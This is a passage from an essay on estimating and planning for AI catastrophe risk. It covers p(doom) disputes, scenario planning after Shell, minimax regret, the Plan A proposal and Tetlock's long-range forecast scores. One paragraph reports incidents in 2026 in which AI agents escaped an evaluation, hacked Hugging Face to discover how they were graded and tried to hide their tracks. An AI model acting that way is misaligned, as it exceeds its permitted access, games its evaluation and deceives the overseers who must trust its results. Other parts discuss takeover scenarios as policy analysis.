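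In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman defends putting numbers on events of this kind. She was then a product manager at Metaculus and had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She points out that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which one reader could take to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. When 23 NATO officers explained what they understood by various expressions of likelihood, their answers differed widely.

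As a contrary example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's remark baffled some experts only because she gave a figure. If she had just called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed that she agreed with them.

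Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, including one in Hickman's own post. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Attackers then use AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The worried person's numbers are consistent, but the sceptic's are not. If an attack with a 1% chance of happening would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the sceptic's original estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, which is ten times what it was. Nobody could have found this error if the sceptic had said "negligible" before the attack and "still very unlikely" after it.

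Her best practical case is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, news outlets ran articles saying that Moscow would not, or probably would not, attack. The forecasters gave readers a better summary of the evidence than the headlines did. But they could follow troop movements and diplomacy day by day, and the answer came within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for questions like this.

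The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Hickman thinks policymakers benefit most from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, and that the details of the p(doom) distribution matter less. She would ask governments how much risk they are willing to accept, so they need at least a rough idea of how much they face.

### Deciding without a probability

Soon after the essay appeared, critics pointed out that if nobody knows the risk, nobody knows that it is low. The essay is vulnerable to this objection. It compares existential risk from AI with an alien invasion, which governments rightly ignore, and its remark about Khan implies that a techno-optimist's estimate should be around 0.015%. It also predicts that restrictions on AI development will increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

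A refusal to estimate doesn't get a government out of choosing, either. Suppose that a rule requiring safety tests would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage. In money alone, the rule is worth having if

p × 0.5 × $20 trillion > $20 billion,

which is true when p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as poor value is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not any official has written a number down.

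*High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, a forum post by a doctoral researcher, turns this into a method. It proposes first finding the thresholds at which a decision changes, then asking only whether the plausible range of p(doom) lies above or below them. In the example, the XPT's medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are both above the 0.2% threshold, so a government that trusted either group could adopt the rule without deciding which was right. If the rule cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which group the government trusted. Rough subjective estimates can therefore support a cheap precaution, even though they are far too uncertain to justify an expensive one.

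Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the other quantities in the calculation are at least as uncertain as p. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call the whole approach "unviable" because a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies might make it easier to monitor, or it might create a single point of failure. If a rule is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, its expected benefit is zero whatever p is. They add that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating liberal principles, and that people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some count everyone who would never be born, which can make the loss so large that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else.

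The point about direction is their strongest, because a better estimate of p would not resolve it. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which requires a baseline. With an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of selling them, and a forecaster has to decide how much of that work to assume.

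But the same doubt applies to the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever came. They recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course. Most of their other proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help in many possible futures, so a government could adopt them without settling on a probability.

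### Speculative risks and the events of 2026

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *AI as Normal Technology* defines a speculative risk as one whose true value may be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to happen.

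Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative in this sense. But the YR4 example shows that a speculative risk can still have a useful probability. The astronomers could give one because they understood the errors in their measurements, but nobody understands the errors in arguments about AI that well.

They think the risk may be zero partly because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that followed instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail long before it had any power. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption is this cautious, citing evidence from medicine. Hospitals are slow to approve AI tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

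In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their standard for government action. They do not rule out precaution, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure relies on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. This is more flexible than the 2024 argument because it allows weak evidence to support a mild measure.

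A series of incidents then occurred in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They now want to make companies liable for what their agents do and to increase investment in methods of controlling them.

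Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents also support their claim that AI progress is continuous enough for problems to show up early. The agents did little serious harm and hid their tracks badly, and the public reaction was fierce. This is the kind of mild but alarming warning that the sceptical superforecasters were counting on. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether companies will change their behaviour as a result.

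They have therefore revised some of the beliefs behind their view of the risk. Because they never gave a probability, readers can't tell whether their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe has doubled, risen a hundredfold or stayed the same. They now write that certainty about cyberattacks is not yet possible but that the evidence warrants urgent action. Although they give no number, to reach that judgement they must still believe the danger is likely enough to justify the drawbacks of acting.

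Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through AI that improves itself (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). Lifland and colleagues have since forecast that in 2027 AI will be able to do all AI research without people. A government that wants to rely on the framework for its plans beyond 2027 has to decide how much weight to give their forecast.

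## The case for planning with several scenarios in place of one forecast

Scenario planners would advise that government to prepare for more than one date instead of betting on one. It would work out what to do if AI could carry out all AI research in 2027, what to do if that took another twenty years, and which measures would help in both cases. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), recommends this approach on the grounds that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. The essay presents scenarios as a complement to forecasts, but people who think no probability can be justified can also use scenarios, because the standard method doesn't require probabilities.

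### From nuclear war to oil

The method grew out of military planning. In the 1950s the physicist Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. No war between nuclear powers had ever happened, so Kahn had no past cases to count. But he thought officials who refused to imagine such a war would be helpless if it came.

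Pierre Wack, an economist, brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Next year usually resembles this one, so companies come to rely on forecasts, which then fail during a major shift, when an accurate one would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

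Wack's early scenarios didn't help much either. In 1970 his team in France built four futures from two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would open up the oil market. Managers learned only that they should do different things in each future. The planners made progress when they began to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, Wack wrote, anyone can tell that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

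For oil, the producing countries' interests were the equivalent of the rain. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more. Saudi Arabia was about to earn more than its government could usefully spend. Shell's managers, who were busy building refineries and ordering tankers, didn't want to hear this, so the planners also wrote a "three-miracles" scenario, in which oil stayed plentiful, and listed the three things it would require. Explorers would have to make large finds in every region at once, producing countries would have to exhaust their reserves for money they could not use, and there could be no war or accident at a time when nobody had spare capacity.

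In September 1972, Shell's planners presented a set of scenarios that tentatively placed a supply crisis in 1975. The crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Before then, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the scenarios. Wack concluded that planners had to change how managers saw the world, and that a well-researched document alone would not do this.

Shell's scenario planning relied on a correct forecast, although scenario planners often say that they are not trying to predict anything. Harvard Business Review (2013) says so of Shell's method, and Wack wrote that his scenarios were less about predicting outcomes than about understanding the forces behind them. But by 1973 he regarded a steep rise in the oil price as certain and treated only its date and size as open. If the producing countries had kept pumping, the same workshops would have prepared Shell for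 a price rise that did not come, and few people would now cite them.

### The standard method, with an AI example

*The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government, describes the version of scenario planning that many officials learn, which starts from a decision. For example, a government might have to choose how to regulate the most capable AI systems, and want to avoid a takeover without giving up the benefits of AI.

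Participants then list the forces that could affect the outcome, under headings such as politics, economics, technology and law, and sort them by importance and certainty. If a force is important and its outcome is fairly certain, the government should act on it now. The data centres that companies are already building might be an example. Participants build the scenarios around important forces with uncertain outcomes. The rest need only occasional attention, or none.

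The group starts with ten or more of these critical uncertainties, picks or assembles two that are independent of each other, and defines two opposite outcomes for each. For AI, the two could be the speed of progress (slow or fast) and the degree of coordination between the leading countries (weak or strong). Combining these outcomes gives four futures. The participants describe life in each future and give it a name that doesn't reveal which one they prefer. They also choose early signs so officials can later recognise which way the world is heading.

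| Future | What happens | Early signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country Lanes (slow, weak coordination) | AI remains a capable assistant into the 2040s, and each country writes its own rules | New models bring smaller gains; talks between governments lapse |
| Convoy (slow, strong coordination) | AI improves gradually under common safety standards | New models bring smaller gains; American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres |
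| Racetrack (fast, weak coordination) | AI does nearly all AI research within a few years, and rival countries hurry to stay ahead | Companies hand most research to AI; governments classify the results |
| Express (fast, strong coordination) | AI does nearly all AI research, but the leading countries monitor one another and can agree to stop | Companies hand most research to AI; governments share test results and agree on inspections |

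Finally, the group tests each policy in all four futures, an exercise planners call wind tunnelling. A policy that works in all four is robust and can go ahead. One that works only in some becomes a contingency plan, or the group changes it until it works in more of them.

The grid's two axes are not really independent. Fast progress might frighten governments into cooperating, or leave them no time to. Strong coordination could also slow AI down on purpose, so that a world that started as Express would come to look like Convoy. "Speed" therefore has to mean how fast AI could advance if nobody held it back. The time horizon is also hard to choose, because the UK Government recommends looking at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty, but Lifland and colleagues expect the full automation of AI research in 2027.

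Wack would have had a more basic complaint, because the grid is built like his failed French one. It shows that fast progress with weak coordination is dangerous, which the government presumably already knew. To learn more, the planners would have to study each player's interests, as Shell studied Iran's, and ask, for example, why a country that is losing the race would or wouldn't accept inspectors. They could also borrow the idea of the three miracles by asking a sceptic to list everything that has to go right for unregulated AI to stay safe, and a worried forecaster to list everything that has to go right for an AI to seize power.

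### Choosing without probabilities

Shell's planners knew they might have the date wrong, so they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil crisis came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. Decision theorists have a general rule of this kind, called minimax regret, which selects the policy whose worst regret across the possible futures is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is how much more it loses there than the best available policy would.

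The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units. They include both the cost of the policy and the harm AI does. Regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Country Lanes | Convoy | Racetrack | Express | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 80 (35) | 50 (30) | 35 |
| Compulsory tests and inspectors | 15 (10) | 12 (7) | 55 (10) | 20 (0) | **10** |
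| Immediate cap on training | 40 (35) | 30 (25) | 45 (0) | 25 (5) | 35 |

In Racetrack, for instance, the cap has the smallest loss, 45. A government that had relied on voluntary commitments would lose 35 more, and that difference is its regret. Compulsory tests are the best choice in only one of the four futures, but their largest regret is 10. A minister can work this out without estimating how likely each future is.

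The result also holds for a wide range of probabilities. If the two slow futures are equally likely, and so are the two fast ones, compulsory tests have the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of fast progress between about 24% and 90%. A sceptic who puts it at 30% and a pessimist who puts it at 85% could therefore vote for the same bill. Because estimates in this field differ so much, this is the best argument for the method.

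But the rule has weaknesses, and they matter more when one of the futures may end in a takeover. It gives every future on the list the same influence, however far-fetched, so whoever writes the list strongly influences the answer. The answer also depends on the sizes of the losses. If a takeover in Racetrack is so bad that all three losses there should be ten times larger, the worst regret for compulsory tests rises to 100 while the cap's stays at 35, so the rule favours the cap. People who can't agree on the probability of a takeover may not agree on how bad it would be either.

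An option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the government considers a fourth policy, a worldwide halt to AI training, with losses of 60, 40, 10 and 30 in the four futures. The halt's worst regret is 55, so the government rejects it under this rule. But the halt does so well in Racetrack that it raises the regret of the other policies there. The worst regret rises to 45 for compulsory tests but stays at 35 for the cap, so adding the halt makes the government switch from tests to the cap. If a halt is possible, it arguably belonged in the table from the start, but no government can be sure that its list of options is complete.

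Researchers at RAND have extended the approach to thousands of computer-generated futures. According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of prediction methods, one early study of climate policy combined thirty inputs into 1,611 futures. A carbon tax was worthwhile in all of them, and subsidies for clean technology were worthwhile except where climate damage was small and the technology spread easily. The researchers then needed probabilities only for those two conditions. A similar study of AI might find that a policy's value depends on one or two questions, such as whether people could contain a hostile system. But it would need a model of how a takeover works, and climate researchers have much better models to start from.

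### Scenario sets for AI

The UK's Government Office for Science published one of the first official sets of AI scenarios in 2023, for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The five scenarios for 2030 range from one in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable systems act unpredictably. They are mainly of historical interest now, since the fast end of the range is no longer hypothetical.

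*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", when progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. The centre finished writing it in April 2025 and wanted policymakers to test their plans against all five. It is unusually open about how it built the scenarios.

The team thought two axes were too few for AI. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. These include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether anyone has a method that keeps very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.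 The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

Each rule for discarding combinations removes many futures at once. For example, the team judged that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research, and this rule alone eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. Another rule holds that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all competitors while America's lead over China is under a year. It eliminates 64, of which 16 had already been eliminated. This rule seems safe if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would also meet both conditions as the Centre for Future Generations words them. The rule therefore removes a future that an American or European planner might badly want to consider.

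The team also left out futures in which powerful open models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. This is reasonable for stress tests, just as a bank would test itself against a crash and not a good year. But it means the set can't be used to estimate probabilities, so three bad endings out of five scenarios would not imply a 60% chance of a bad ending.

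### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with another long scenario, called Plan A. The project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a proposal to slow AI down.

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group behind the plan calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. Companies keep improving their systems, up to a limit that both governments raise together, until AI matches the best human experts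 in the mid-2030s. They then pause at that level and have the AIs work, under close guard, on making superintelligence safe.

In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that he and his co-authors see a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and that even then he would expect a catastrophe about 15% of the time. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids disaster.

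Writing the plan out in detail improved it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* reports that the group wanted the two governments to agree on a pause early in the story, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. The group added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what it recommends governments do now. A short list of principles might never have exposed the gap. The group also checks whether every player in each proposal is following its own interests, because a treaty that looks fine in outline may depend on a country ignoring an easy way to cheat.

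But a single detailed plan doesn't replace several scenarios. In Plan A, America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. A planner in Wack's tradition would want to know what happens to the plan if the president is foolish, if China refuses, or if AI progress stalls. Plan A does cover the case where the deal collapses. The countries are then supposed to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that a renewed race would not go even faster than the old one. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed to a possibility the story omits, that the US government might take over the AI companies. The AI Futures Project says that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is getting too attached to it, and that good policies should also work in many other plausible worlds.

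### Tabletop exercises

Planners can have people act out a scenario instead of writing it alone. In a tabletop exercise, each participant takes a role, such as a president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself, and decides what to do as events unfold. The AI Futures Project finds that this makes the resulting scenarios more realistic, because players pursue their roles' interests rather than cooperating just to advance the plot.

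There is some evidence that role-play can help people forecast. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite a study in which groups of students acted out six conflicts and reached resolutions that matched the real outcomes well. They suggest that this works because the players share the motives of the people they are imitating. That explanation would cover the players acting as the president and the chief executive, but it gives little reason to trust the player acting as a superintelligence, who has human motives and abilities and must guess what a superintelligence's would be.

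### How imagined futures distort judgement

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people regularly rated a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most people then thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

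Perhaps some participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Another experiment avoids that problem and is closer to what scenario planners do. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked a different group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. On average, the second group gave the higher probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe even though it added a condition.

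Wright and Goodwin point out that a chain of events seems especially likely when each event causes the next, so people who build scenarios may become more confident that they can foresee the future, when they should become less confident. They recommend writing several scenarios with different chains of causes, so that no single story dominates people's thinking. The AI Futures Project gives similar advice.

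Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts imagine many futures (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). He asked them to estimate the chances of broad outcomes for countries they knew well, then took them through scenarios that divided each outcome into more specific possibilities. When the experts gave each possibility its own probability, the totals came to more than 100%. Each future seemed reasonably likely while they were thinking about it, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough.

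The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, with better calibration and resolution. Their open-mindedness, which usually helped them, made them too ready to believe every scenario.

In an invented example for AI, a forecaster might start with a 10% chance of a takeover and a 90% chance of none. After a workshop, she gives 6% to a takeover by hacking, 5% to one through military robots, 7% to one through growing dependence and 4% to one by persuasion, which makes 22%. She gives three ways of avoiding a takeover 40%, 35% and 30%, so her total is 127%. Dividing everything by 1.27 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a takeover is then 17%, up from the 10% she started with.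 She may have learned about routes she had overlooked, or the workshop may have presented more kinds of takeover than ways of avoiding one, and she can't tell which from the arithmetic.

Defenders of scenario planning fairly reply that the standard method doesn't require participants to estimate probabilities. A government can test a policy in four futures without believing that any of them is likely. And if people start out refusing to consider a disaster, pushing them to take it seriously may do more good than harm. But participants are likely to form some idea of the probabilities anyway, and will use it when they next discuss budgets.

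Writing scenarios also doesn't reliably widen the range of outcomes people consider. In a note to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Paul Schoemaker, another former Shell planner, reports that people who have to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes become more certain of a narrow range, because they find their own reasons hard to believe. Wright and Goodwin add that participants tend to write about whatever is already in the news. They recommend inviting outsiders with contrary views and working backwards, by assuming that the worst has already happened and asking what could have caused it. In one experiment, this change in perspective helped people think of more causes. A group studying AI would start by assuming a takeover had happened and look for paths that could have led to it.

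### Does it improve decisions?

If scenario planning is meant to improve decisions, the test is whether organisations that use it make better ones. Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for fp21 and found good evidence for trained human forecasters and for statistical models. He found little beyond anecdote for foresight, the family of methods that includes scenario planning.

One study assessed 70 companies in 2008 and checked their profits seven years later. Those whose foresight work matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for those that did one level too little or too much. But companies that judge their needs well are probably well run in other ways too, and the study can't separate the effect of foresight work from that of good management.

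Researchers who followed up particular scenario exercises have mostly found satisfied participants and few consequences. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy. People who had worked on scenarios for New Zealand's health system in 1997 said twenty years later that their colleagues had soon forgotten the scenarios. There are also successes. Some of the US Coast Guard's planning in 1998 helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Shell's scenario planning is the most famous success. But advocates choose which cases to write up, and some of the researchers also sell scenario planning as consultants.

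In exercises on infrastructure, participants changed their minds about particular investments according to how useful those investments were in the scenario they had worked on. This should worry anyone who organises such workshops, because the choice of scenario can affect which way opinions move. An organiser who wanted support for a cap on AI training could hand out Racetrack and omit Country Lanes.

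Scherer thinks the lack of evidence calls for caution but is no reason to give up, partly because hardly anybody has run a proper test. Governments could run one cheaply by picking at random which of several similar agencies hold a scenario exercise, recording all the agencies' plans beforehand, and checking a few years later which had coped better with unexpected events. Cyberattacks, chip shortages and sudden jumps in AI ability would provide results, though an AI takeover never would.

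Forecasters have not passed this test either. They can show that their probabilities are accurate, at least over short periods, but accuracy helps only if somebody acts on the forecasts. Scholars who reviewed the forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies found virtually no evidence that analysts had used even the best forecasts in their reports.

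## How accurate forecasts over decades have been

Even good forecasters' accuracy is well established only over short periods. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, were for one to six months ahead, while a forecast of an AI takeover by 2100 covers 74 years. Superforecasters' estimates that the risk is below 1% are reliable only if their accuracy holds over at least part of that longer period, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

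Superforecasters' accuracy seems to hold up well for forecasts up to a year ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, in a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports unpublished tournament results on how often people's probability estimates were on the right side of 50%. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did four months before the close. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but one year of data is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are 70 years ahead.

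### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, all with training in world politics, for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them.

Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular countries would split or their borders would move. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known warning signs. They wanted to avoid hopeless questions, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and very easy ones, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

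Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear cases and 9 of the 40 border cases ended in change. The five nuclear changes come from only three events: India's and Pakistan's weapons tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups had answered questions about them.

The researchers counted people as experts if the topic was central to their work. They compared everyone with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the true frequency of change over the period. The figures are average Brier scores, so lower is better.

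| | Nuclear weapons, all periods | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, all periods | Borders, 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.097 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.15 |
| Always the base rate | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Always "no change" | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts did best by a clear margin. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance of an event above 50%, it did not happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

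Nuclear experts overestimated the risk of proliferation by less than non-experts did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the experts to exaggerate the danger they study, since their careers benefit if proliferation seems important. Forecasters did not always overestimate risk. Over 25 years, their nuclear forecasts were on average six percentage points too high, but their border forecasts were three points too low.

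The border experts were no better than the non-experts, though both groups beat the base rate. The base rate was harder to beat because it used the true frequency, which nobody could have known in 1997. But it gave every country the same chance, so to beat it a forecaster mainly had to see that Sudan was more likely to break up than Canada. The average error also grew 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons, and after 25 years the forecasters had little of their advantage over the base rate left.

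### How much the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also concede that they asked easy questions during a calm period of history.

With so few events, luck matters a great deal. Judging by the published averages and spreads, about half of the nuclear experts' advantage at 25 years comes from the five positive cases, and so from the decisions of three governments. The researchers checked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then also built one, it would have shrunk but not disappeared.

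The answer scale is a fault that matters more for AI. It had only eleven points, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The researchers told participants to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. On this scale, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% would both have become zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell such probabilities apart 25 years ahead, which is what much of the argument over AI is about.

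The 1997 participants also answered one question that resembles takeover more closely. They estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The table gives the average answers, along with the figures that each group's ten-year answer would imply if the yearly risk were constant. The implied figures are not in the study.

| Period | Nuclear experts | Implied by their ten-year answer | Non-experts | Implied by their ten-year answer |
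| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers are close to what a steady risk of about 0.5% a year would give. The non-experts' answers rise too slowly to fit any steady risk, although some of them may have thought the first decade was the most dangerous. Averaging the answers of people who disagree also slows the rise.

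The experts have the better scores so far because there was no nuclear war, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through all 25 years. The two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 50 and 100 years, so trusting the group with the better record would barely change a reader's view of the coming decades.

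### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

Daniel Treisman, one of three specialists in world politics who wrote commentaries on the study, proposed that the difference lay in "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. Expertise helps when causes are moderately regular, because everyone can predict the result when they are very regular and nobody can when they are very irregular. A country can't build a bomb without certain materials, engineers, money and a government willing to defy other countries, and a specialist can check for each of these. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to check in the same way.

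Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues replied in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* with a new analysis that fits this idea. They measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, experts scored 98% over 5 years and 97% over 25, while non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

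Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that the non-experts had reasoned from a simple theory in which any threatened country that can build a bomb will eventually want one. Her explanation fits some of the forecasts. Non-experts gave Taiwan 7% and Saudi Arabia 14%, while experts gave them 1% and 6%. But non-experts also gave higher figures than experts did to the least likely countries, and lower figures to the three that did go nuclear. People who knew less, and therefore stayed nearer the middle of the scale, would have produced the same pattern.

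The third commentator, Poast, objected to the whole exercise. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, he argues that a good theory of politics rarely gives a plain yes or no. His example is John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who warned in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war if the NATO alliance dissolved. Most people remember the prediction as a failure, while Poast considers it quite accurate. It would be fairer to call it untested, since NATO grew instead of dissolving.

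In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. They agreed that a minister would learn more from hearing what would raise or lower the risk of an Iranian bomb than from a single probability, and that forecasting specialists don't yet offer what specialists in world politics need. But some conditional forecasts can never be scored. The LEAP panel gave separate risks for slow and rapid AI progress, and at most one of those scenarios will happen.

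### Why older forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy should rely on its own long-range forecasts, so he looked for large collections of past long-range forecasts that someone had checked for accuracy. His main finding was that he could learn very little from them.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast put "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable." Another from that year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that might fit a chess computer or might fit nothing built by then. Some forecasters were more specific. One predicted in 1972 that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements.

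Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

Studies of old forecasts also usually lack a baseline, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. In one study of mental health care, forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not. They got 13 of the 18 right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. An informed person making quick guesses might easily have matched the forecasters, but nobody collected such guesses in 1981 for comparison.

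Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He also checked the published scores for expert predictions and found that accuracy declined less over time than he had assumed. Tetlock had written that this accuracy declined towards chance five years out, which people often wrongly take to mean that experts do no better than chance after five years.

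### Forecasts of technology

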